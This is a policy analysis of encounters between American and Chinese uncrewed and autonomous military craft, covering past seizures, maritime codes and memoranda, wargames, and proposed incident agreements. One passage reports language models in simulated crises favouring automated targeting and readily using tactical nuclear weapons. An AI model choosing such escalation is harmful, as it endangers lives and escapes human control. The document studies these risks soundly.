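This was most likely an exercise, since nobody is known to have complained of losing a vessel and "unidentified" is a natural label for a practice target. The video shows that the army is practising strikes on uncrewed boats, but it isn't evidence that China has attacked a foreign craft. In the captioned scenario, the drones attack a vessel that nobody has identified. In 2016, Chinese commentators described a more cautious sequence, in which forces identify and verify a craft before driving it away.

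No seizure or collision involving an American and a Chinese uncrewed craft seems to have become public between 2024 and early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because the Lightfish video stayed private for six weeks and either government might prefer to say nothing about a lost underwater drone.

### Iran captures an American underwater drone

In the closest recent parallel to the glider's seizure, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced on 8 September 2026 that they had "trapped" an American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) reports that Iranian state media identified the craft as a Dive-LD, a 19-foot autonomous underwater vehicle made by the American company Anduril. A Dive-LD can work for up to ten days without returning to base and costs about $2.5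 million, roughly 17 times as much as the glider.

The Pentagon said an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying the region's waters "in support of ongoing operations". It called the drone an older model that had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. Both governments may be telling the truth about the capture, since a broken-down drone is easy to catch. The claim that it collected no sensitive data seems less plausible, since the survey was supporting a war. Press TV's *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026) claims that Iran could learn about American technology, navigation and the seabed from the drone, but Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and had strong reason to exaggerate the drone's value.

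In 2016 the Pentagon also played down the glider's value, but it claimed immunity and demanded the glider back. It did neither in its statement to Reuters about the Dive-LD, probably more because of the circumstances than the craft. The United States and Iran were at war, and in an armed conflict each side may capture the other's military equipment. They were not at war in 2022, when Iran quickly returned the Saildrones it had taken. This time Iran released close-up film of the drone's sensors and panels, as The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* describes. The quick returns of 2016 and 2022 are therefore a poor guide to what China would do with an American drone during a conflict.

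The United States had prepared for such losses. Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, considers the capture significant but notes that the Dive-LD was designed to be risked in contested waters. The naval analyst Collin Koh had said much the same about the glider. A navy that expects to lose drones has less reason to fight over one, but it may also send them to places where a rival will take them.

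The war may make navies more suspicious of uncrewed boats. The Maritime Executive calls it the first conflict in which uncrewed vessels have had a significant public role in American operations. Those operations included attacks, surveillance and a search for downed pilots. Seasats is also developing a larger boat, the Quickfish, with a bay that could hold aerial drones or possibly munitions. Captains now have more reason to wonder whether a small uncrewed boat approaching them is armed, and it has no crew they can ask.

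### A near-miss between allies

An incident in South Korea shows how easily a military can misidentify even a friendly drone. On 29 July 2026 the US military texted an official in a South Korean army corps its plan to fly a drone near the border with North Korea. The official, assuming the drone would fly low enough for the corps to approve the flight on its own, replied that there was no restriction and told no one else. The drone flew higher, and South Korean forces, unaware of the plan, took it for an unidentified aircraft and prepared to intercept it. This account comes from a South Korean Joint Chiefs of Staff official who spoke to local reporters, as reported in Xinhua's *S. Korea-U.S. communication error leads to near-interception of U.S. drone* (2026).

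The error was human and could have happened with a crewed aircraft. South Korean procedure required a written flight plan approved by a higher air or ground command, but the two sides had got used to doing without one. Still, a pilot in the cockpit might have noticed the fighters and answered them. The case is worrying for the United States and China because the South Koreans had so much in their favour. They were allies of the drone's operators, they were about to hold a joint exercise, and one of their officials had the flight plan in his phone. American commanders do not normally tell China where their surveillance drones will fly, so a Chinese commander has to identify them without any of this help.

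### The 2014 code for ships

Twenty-one navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) at a meeting in Qingdao in April 2014. It gives naval ships and aircraft that meet by chance common radio channels, signals and short English phrases, so that one captain can tell another what his ship is doing. It also lists actions a prudent commander should avoid, such as aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at the other ship, or shining lasers in a way that could injure people aboard.

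The Code applies to naval ships and aircraft and has no provisions for uncrewed ones. A large uncrewed vessel that belongs to a navy might count as a naval ship. Whether a glider counts depends on the definition of a ship, which was also in dispute in 2016. The Code does not cover private boats or coastguards, so the Lightfish falls outside it unless it was working for the navy.

Its communication procedures assume that someone on each side is listening and can reply in time. An operator ashore could do this for an uncrewed boat with a working radio and data link. A glider is underwater most of the time and has nobody to hear a voice call, so a crew that finds one has to call its support ship, if there is one nearby and they can guess which ship it is.

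In 2016, however, both navies had already adopted the Code, and the Bowditch's crew did call the Chinese ship by radio, so the glider's lack of a crew did not cause the failure of communication. The Chinese officers chose not to hand the glider over. The Code helps captains who want to avoid an accident, but it contains no instruction to leave another navy's equipment alone, and its list of actions to avoid doesn't include taking it.

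The main rules for a private drone are the international collision regulations, which require every vessel at sea to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". An operator watching through cameras may satisfy this, but lawyers have not settled the question, and a destroyer's crew can't know how well the operator sees them.

### The 2014 memorandum and its 2015 annex

The American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum in November 2014 on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. Its detailed rules, which build on the collision regulations and CUES, covered only ships at first. Under these rules, ships should keep a safe distance and announce their movements early. In September 2015 the two ministries added an annex for aircraft.

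The air annex sets no minimum distance between aircraft and leaves pilots to judge what is safe in the circumstances. Under the annex, pilots should identify themselves and communicate by radio, avoid reckless manoeuvres, and refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". These rules address the kind of behaviour that preceded the Hainan collision, when Chinese pilots had been flying very close to American aircraft.

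The annex contains no procedure for meeting a drone, whether or not a drone formally counts as a military aircraft under it. A Reaper's pilot in a ground station could follow most of the rules by answering radio calls through the aircraft and keeping a steady course. But a remote pilot sees less than one in a cockpit and reacts after a delay, and the pilot of an intercepting fighter can't use hand signals or read anyone's face. If the drone has lost its data link, a radio call gets no answer, and the fighter pilot can't tell a technical failure from a refusal. Players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames tended to assume the worst in this situation.

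The annex also protects drones less in practice, because much of the incentive to obey it comes from the danger to people. A fighter pilot who flies too close to a P-8A risks killing its crew and starting a crisis like the one in 2001, whereas flying too close to a Triton drone endangers only the pilot and an expensive aircraft. The Russian pilots who dumped fuel on an American Reaper over the Black Sea in 2023 may have reasoned this way.

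Neither the Code nor the memorandum would have helped with the balloon. Both cover encounters between military ships and aircraft, usually in international waters or airspace. China called the balloon civilian, and it was drifting over American territory, where following rules about safe distances would not have made its presence acceptable.

### The military maritime talks

The latest talks under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and combined the year's second working-group meeting with the annual session. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), the officers reviewed how the two militaries had followed the rules of behaviour over the past year and discussed ways to make encounters safer. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military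 Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) gives much the same account and names the 2014 memorandum as the document under review.

The agreement can cover uncrewed craft as written, since officers may raise any matter of safety at sea. In 2016, the Pentagon promised to use it to address the glider incident. Neither Chinese account of the Shanghai meeting mentions drones, but both are only a few sentences long, so the officers may still have discussed them. The officers also agreed on topics for 2027, which have not become public.

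These talks take place weeks or months after an encounter, so they don't depend on anyone answering a radio. They can help the two sides work out what went wrong, but not identify a craft while it is still in the water. A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said that regular dialogue could reduce miscalculation and that emergency mechanisms could keep unexpected incidents from getting worse. Responding to an incident as it unfolds requires a crisis channel rather than these talks.

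### The AI dialogue and the AI incident channel

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The White House's version uses "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China's uses "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) sets the two texts side by side and treats the terms as equivalent. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

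Neither text defines an incident or mentions military craft. The announcement followed weeks of public calls for tighter regulation of AI, which suggests that officials were thinking more of AI models than of drones. The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also separates AI from military matters. The AI channel is one of eight numbered items, while a paragraph at the end reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

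The AI channel probably does not cover an encounter between a drone and a warship, although nothing in the text rules it out. If faulty software sent an American drone into a Chinese ship, each government would have to decide whether this was an AI incident or a military one. If they decided differently, an urgent message could reach an office that was not expecting it.

Some had hoped for something more specific. In May 2026, before an earlier meeting between the two presidents, Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese analysts expected the leaders to focus on broad political questions, such as setting up channels for military AI risks.

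Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and accounts of what they agreed about AI differ. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while in the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

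Bessent's version is compatible with the Chinese one, since keeping AI under human control could include military decisions. But without a text, neither government can hold the other to it. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments wrote in their accounts of a Biden–Xi meeting that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if Bessent is right, a promise about decisions would not establish how two crews should behave around a drone or whom they should call about it.

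The military memorandum is the more promising of the September agreements for this purpose, because it would presumably apply to any encounter between the two armed forces, whether or not the craft involved have crews. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement about it as light on details. There is no public sign that the two militaries had signed it by early December, and the Chinese accounts of the Shanghai talks do not mention it. The two countries already have a telephone link between defence ministers and, since the 2023 summit, an agreement to connect regional commanders. China's defence minister refused to use the ministers' link after the balloon was shot down, so the memorandum's usefulness will depend largely on whether it commits each side to answer.

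## What would change if the craft made its own decisions

The glider China seized in 2016 was following a route its operators had programmed, and the 2023 balloon mostly drifted with the wind. Both incidents show how governments behave when a craft has no crew, but they are much weaker evidence about craft that choose their own actions, because people made all the important decisions. Software probably had the most influence in February 2023, when NORAD changed its radar settings, but even then political leaders approved the shootdowns.

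### Actions that nobody chose

In 2016 American officials could not tell whether a ship's captain or someone in Beijing had decided to take the glider. In 2023 Biden doubted that China's leaders had known where the balloon was. Governments already have to respond to acts that a rival's leaders may not have ordered, and autonomous craft would raise the same doubt. But in 2016 a person made the decision, so Chinese officials could ask why. If software selects an action, its owners may need days to work out the reason, and may find that nobody intended the action.

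In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, give the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A human captain can work out what that means in a situation nobody foresaw, and can ignore an instruction that no longer makes sense. The commander of an autonomous craft has to decide its responses in advance. The craft might then do something the commander would not have wanted, even though the software worked as its programmers intended.

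Current language models can interpret broad guidance like this order, so Horowitz and Scharre's claim that even the most advanced AI could not is now out of date. But a small patrol boat may run much simpler software. A navy would also need to know that a more capable system would still interpret the order sensibly while a rival jammed its sensors or tried to mislead it.

Errors in military software have already killed people. *Machine Failing* (2024) discusses the American Patriot air-defence system that failed to intercept an Iraqi missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The missile killed 28 soldiers. The system's computer counted time in tenths of a second but could store a tenth only approximately, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second at each count. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to a third of a second. The missile travelled more than 500 metres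 in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. *Machine Failing* traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, which can leave flaws that appear only when operators use a system in the field.

In 2003 another Patriot system made the opposite error and classified a British jet as an incoming missile. Its American crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen. Britain, an ally, accepted that this was an accident, but China might be less ready to believe that about a similar error.

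### Less time to consult

In 2016 and 2023, the two governments had days to decide what to do. An armed boat's software could respond to a boarding party in less than a second, while a government has at least 48 hours just to answer a request for a call on the defence ministers' line.

Letting a craft decide whether to fire a single shot would change less than it might seem, because a human captain under attack wouldn't call his capital first either. The greater danger is that two autonomous systems could react to each other, and the 2016 and 2023 incidents offer no guide to that. For example, an American boat might switch on its targeting radar whenever an unknown vessel comes within 500 metres, while a Chinese boat might treat targeting radar as the start of an attack. Each rule would look defensive to the people who wrote it, but together they could turn a close pass into an exchange of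 fire before anyone ashore noticed.

In the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes Scharre's comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another, and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. Exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

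Governments also have reasons to be cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that some warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that governments will act against their own interests. Leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want systems that work. This is a good argument about nuclear weapons, but it is weaker for patrol boats. A navy may give a cheap boat more freedom because it can accept losing it.

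### Weapons, and software worth keeping

General VanHerck could let the balloon drift over Alaska because he judged that it posed no physical threat, and the Chinese sailors could lift the glider out of the water by hand. Both would have been harder with an armed craft. A captain who sees one approaching has reason to fire early, and sailors who want to capture one may prefer to disable it from a distance. There was already doubt about a craft's weapons in 2016, when a Chinese naval researcher made a point of saying that the glider contained no explosives, but nobody thought it might shoot.

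Arming a craft might also prevent some seizures. China in 2016 and Iran in 2022 took craft that could not resist, and an armed boat is a less tempting target. But any seizure that still happened might be more likely to kill someone.

The glider used mostly commercial technology, so China lost little by giving it back. An autonomous craft would be more like the balloon, whose wreckage the United States kept to study. The craft's software could reveal how it distinguishes a threat from a passing ship, and hundreds of similar craft might be running the same program. A navy that lost one might have to rewrite the software for all of them, and the rival would have good reason to delay returning the captured craft.

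A rival can also learn about the software without capturing anything. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired submarine commander Thomas Shugart, describes "stimulative intelligence", deliberately provoking an uncrewed craft to see how it reacts. The United States did much the same to China's air defences in November 1964, when it sent a drone to provoke them. An uncrewed craft's reaction reveals its operators' training if it is remotely piloted, or its programming if it is autonomous. Navies may therefore have more reason to provoke autonomous craft than they had to interfere with a glider.

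### What players did in wargames

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports an early wargame with autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

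The players' signals might also fail because, according to Shugart's report for CNAS, a rival can't readily check whether a craft is autonomous or remotely controlled. A government could give its vessels more autonomy as a warning, and the other side might never notice.

*Algorithmic Stability* describes a set of crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. The researchers varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI and found no observable effect on players' strategies. Players generally tried to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools, whatever they knew about the rival's AI. This result is compatible with RAND's, because CSIS tested how people plan around a rival's AI, while the trouble in RAND's game came from how fast the machines acted.

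The wargame most relevant to an accident at sea is in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). Its players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who advised the US president as an American carrier group faced many small boats of China's maritime militia in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, each team was told whether a new AI-enabled weapon had high or low accuracy and whether its crew had good or poor training, then recommended rules for using it. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The teams then planned a response to China, which wanted to escalate in some versions of the game and to keep things as they were in others.

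Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended, but with only about 24 teams in each condition, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. China's attitude did change the teams' responses, which suggests that after an accident the American government would pay most attention to what China did next. But every team played the country whose weapon had misfired, so none had to decide how to respond to the casualties, as China's leaders would.

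Lamparth and colleagues also had three language models play the game, including GPT-4o. For about half of the 21 possible actions, the models chose the action as often as the human teams did. Two of the three were more likely than people to use the new weapon for automated targeting, though all three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. These models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones would do.

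In autumn 2025, Keating took part in a game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in which American congressional staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese generals. They had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The system had been right 95% of the time in tests but had never been used in combat. Every group insisted that a person approve each shot, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans on a US ship, and the United States moved towards a formal alliance with Taiwan.

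The players' caution is encouraging, though they were Americans guessing how Chinese generals would think. They were right not to trust the test score. If its mistakes were independent, a system that is right 95% of the time would be more likely than not to make at least one in 14 decisions. They might not be, because ships running the same software could all misread an unusual event in the same way.

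### How the public might judge an accident

Surveys have mostly asked whether people support using autonomous weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment, notes that people often oppose such weapons in ordinary polls, but that support in American experiments depends on the circumstances. Many of those experiments used terrorists as the target, which may have raised approval, and terrorists are a very different target from Chinese sailors in a small boat. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers general attitudes to AI and support for military AI in nine countries.

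*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative American sample. One varied a drone's autonomy and measured how much people blamed its operators when a mistake killed civilians. Blame matters in a crisis because a government that can name a responsible officer can discipline that officer. But if an American vessel hurt Chinese sailors, China's leaders would face more pressure from their own public than from Americans, and a public may be much less forgiving when a foreign machine has killed its own people.

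### Whether a claim of malfunction would help

Blaming a malfunction could help both governments avoid escalation. The government that owns the craft can express regret without admitting a hostile decision, and the other can hold back without appearing to tolerate an attack. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan, and India called it an accident. There were no casualties, and Pakistan did not retaliate, though Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, recall fears that it might. India first blamed a technical malfunction. In August, after the danger had passed, it dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures, which showed that its first explanation was incomplete at best.

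The balloon shows how such a claim can fail to persuade. China's claim that wind had blown the balloon off course was probably true, but the Pentagon rejected it along with the much less credible story about weather research. If the owner of an autonomous craft lied about its mission, the other side would have little reason to believe an honest account of a software fault.

Even a government with a good record would have trouble convincing a rival that its craft had malfunctioned, because it would probably claim a malfunction whether or not there had been one. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) builds this problem into simulated nuclear crises between language models by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Under the rules, as quoted in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the design, "only the affected player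 knows the escalation was accidental". Keating reports that the models in the study were very ready to use tactical nuclear weapons, but that other researchers have prompted models to escalate less. A piece in War on the Rocks calls for researchers to calibrate both the AI players and the games before drawing conclusions. The study is better as a description of the problem than as a forecast of what presidents would do.

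A government that blames an incident on faulty software can make its claim more convincing by doing something that would hurt it if the claim were false. It could withdraw all craft that run the same software, let outsiders examine the evidence or pay compensation promptly. Withdrawing the craft would be hard for a navy that depended on them, especially in a crisis. But if they stayed at sea, the rival government could ask why the navy was still using software its own government had just called faulty.

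An explanation can help end a dispute even if the other side doesn't believe it. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States blamed outdated maps. Chinese officials rejected this explanation, and crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing. But China did not retaliate with force, and the two governments eventually agreed on compensation. In 2016 American officials took back the glider without believing that China had mistaken it for a hazard. A claim that an autonomous craft malfunctioned could also help if both governments already wanted to end the dispute.

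### A hypothetical seizure that goes wrong

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed 12-metre US Navy boat armed with a machine gun is patrolling off Luzon in December and has lost its data link. At 10 a.m. a Chinese navy ship lowers an inflatable boat with six sailors, much as in 2016. The US boat plays a recorded warning and tries to move away, but the sailors get a rope onto it. Its software classifies this as an attack and fires a short burst that wrecks the inflatable's engine.

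Suppose first that nobody is hurt. The Chinese captain has six people in a disabled boat next to an American vessel's machine gun, and he doesn't know whether the gun will fire again. He will probably shoot at the American vessel. The restraint that countries have shown over remote-controlled craft would help here, because he can sink the vessel without killing any Americans, and Washington is likely to protest without striking back. The main danger in these first minutes is a second American vessel nearby. If its software classifies the Chinese gunfire as an attack on the group, it may fire on a ship with a full crew before any American officer knows of the problem.

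It is 9 p.m. in Washington, and the first clear report may be a radio call or a video from China. Officials will want to deny an attack at once, but they will not yet know whether the software failed or followed its rules. They would do better to say that they did not order the shooting and are investigating. If they claim a malfunction and investigators then find that the vessel worked as designed, China will treat the first statement as a lie.

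By the next morning in Washington, a settlement like the one in 2016 is possible. China could hand back the vessel or its wreckage, the United States could pay for the inflatable, and each could keep its own account of who was at fault. The obvious obstacles are that China might want to keep the software and would ask whether other American vessels had orders to shoot at its sailors. If Washington refused to answer, Chinese captains might start firing on such vessels before they came close.

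Now suppose that the burst kills two of the sailors. Lin-Greenberg's hypothesis is then much less reassuring, because it concerns how a state reacts to losing a machine, and China has lost people. One player in Lin-Greenberg's wargames said, "Once [you] put the body into it, it changes the interaction between states." The American vessel has no crew, so sinking it would not match the harm China has suffered. If China's leaders wanted a proportionate response, they would have to target people, perhaps on the American ship that launched the vessel. The lack of a crew made retaliation less likely in Lin-Greenberg's games, but here it could lead China to choose a more dangerous target.

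The death of the Chinese pilot in 2001 did not lead to an armed reprisal, and these deaths need not either. But China then held 24 Americans, and their release gave the two governments something definite to agree on. In this case China might hold only a damaged boat. The United States would have to offer something else, most likely an apology, money for the families and a pause in armed autonomous patrols. The president would have to decide whether to apologize, and a pause would anger the Navy and some in Congress. If China published a video of the deaths that afternoon, its leaders would find it harder to accept anything less.

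Restraint is most likely to fail at two points in the first day. The first is in the minutes after the shot, when other machines or a frightened captain may respond. The second comes later, if people have died and China demands an assurance that it won't happen again, but the United States doesn't yet know why it happened.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for close encounters between American and Soviet forces. Their agreement would set rules for how autonomous craft behave, have governments share information about deployments in disputed areas and let their militaries consult after an incident, possibly over a hotline. The rules would cover outward behaviour because a rival can watch what a craft does but cannot inspect its code.

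One proposed rule is a "shoot-second posture", under which an autonomous craft never fires unless someone fires at it. If every country followed this rule, two such craft could meet without either starting a fight. But the rule doesn't settle how a craft should respond to a seizure like China's in 2016, in which no shots were fired. Under a strict version, the craft would let sailors take it, while under a looser version that counts boarding as an attack, it might kill people to protect a machine. The strict version is safer, and a navy would accept it more readily if it expected to get captured craft back.

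Shugart (2024) explains in *Uncrewed but Confident* how to fit uncrewed craft into existing rules, and points out that the US–China memorandum of 2014 seems to exclude uncrewed warships because of how it defines its terms. Under the memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. Extending this clause to uncrewed craft would forbid a repeat of the 2016 seizure. The two governments could also require each side to return, within a few days and without examining its software, any craft it had picked up for safety reasons. China could still claim that it was removing a hazard, but it would no longer have an excuse for keeping the craft.

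Agreements like this often fail to prevent incidents but may make them less serious. American and Soviet ships had fewer and milder collisions after their 1972 agreement, but Soviet warships still bumped American ones in 1988. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border, and their soldiers fought with fists and clubs when they clashed in 2020. Men died, but a gunfight would probably have killed more.

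Shugart also thinks the United States should adopt rules for uncrewed craft even if China refuses. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes the exercise he ran with the Hoover Institution to test his proposals. The exercise was set about six years in the future, when an American carrier group goes to support the Philippines and both sides deploy large numbers of uncrewed craft. The participants concluded that unilateral rules would reduce the risk of accidents. Shugart argues that the United States would give up little, since it would probably program its craft to follow such rules anyway.

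That argument is persuasive for ordinary patrols. But Shugart accepts that either government might set the rules aside in a serious crisis, partly because it could use uncrewed craft to apply pressure without risking lives. His draft measures would let each side exempt its craft at any time, except from a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. This option makes the measures easier to accept, but their protection could disappear just when the two navies most distrusted each other.

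### Markings, distress signals and logs

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that autonomous craft could carry lights, paint or radio signals that show how much autonomy they have. They recognise that a navy might lie, that levels of autonomy are hard to define, and that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own systems' settings. A foreign captain would be even more likely to misread a signal. A marking that showed the craft's owner and whether it was armed would be more useful, because sailors could often check those facts for themselves or compare them with other information.

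Shugart proposes a signal to show that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. Crewed ships that cannot manoeuvre normally already show a similar signal, two red lights one above the other. Such a warning would be more believable than a claim of malfunction made after someone had been hurt. It would also show a rival that the craft was easy to capture, and give China a better safety argument for seizing it than it had in 2016. Navies will probably be reluctant to use the signal without a reliable promise that the craft would be returned.

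After an incident, a craft's logs could show what its sensors detected, which rule its software applied and whether an operator had sent an order. Wallin and Reddie argue that governments need to agree on what counts as a system behaving properly, and that existing international standards bodies could help. Without that agreement, two teams of engineers could read the same log and disagree about whether the craft had failed.

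The owner could also edit a log before sharing it. To make this harder, the craft could regularly send a neutral organisation a digital fingerprint of its log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The fingerprint would not prove that the original record was complete. Sharing a full log might also reveal secrets about sensors and tactics. The United States has not published its technical analysis of the balloon, so it seems unlikely to give China a complete log from one of its own weapons. An extract covering the minutes around the incident is more realistic.

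### Chinese proposals and objections

Measures of this kind have some support in the Chinese military. Horowitz and Scharre cite Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, who argued in 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as an example. Zhou was not announcing government policy, however.

Checking compliance would be harder to agree on. Shugart's report for CNAS, citing research by Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese arms control policy, says Chinese officials tend to think inspections favour the stronger country. They also tend to prefer multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones and to want trust before verification, whereas Western governments hope verification will create trust. These objections are not unreasonable from Beijing's point of view. American craft operate near China far more often than Chinese craft do near the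 United States, so a promise to leave such craft alone would mostly restrict the Chinese, although a duty to share logs or announce deployments might at first apply mostly to the Americans.

Mark Valencia, the analyst at a Chinese institute, expected attacks on drones to become a way of sending a strong signal without targeting people. In The Diplomat, he proposed voluntary guidelines for drones in, over and under "waters under foreign jurisdiction". That wording emphasizes the coastal state's rights, which suits China better than the United States. Horowitz and Scharre mention that governments could also keep autonomous systems out of other countries' EEZs. Washington would almost certainly refuse, because it would have to give up freedom of navigation for autonomous craft after defending it for every other kind.

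At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China has supported banning a narrow class of them. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can control or switch off once they are active. Such a ban would probably not cover the vessel in the scenario if its operators could normally stop it, even though they had lost contact at the time.

Little detailed work on such agreements existed until recently. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop partly funded by a $100,000 grant. One participant thought the attendees had spent more hours in one day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous systems than anyone had spent before. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises the case for acting early, which is that militaries can already use the technology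 but have not yet decided what their future systems will look like.

Horowitz suggested again in 2026 that an agreement could build on the existing US–China maritime talks. It could also build on the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries promised in September 2026. The memorandum could require each side to notify the other when it loses control of an armed craft, and to return any craft it picks up. Neither duty would require Beijing to accept American surveys or Washington to accept limits on where it sails, and each government could see whether the other had returned a craft.
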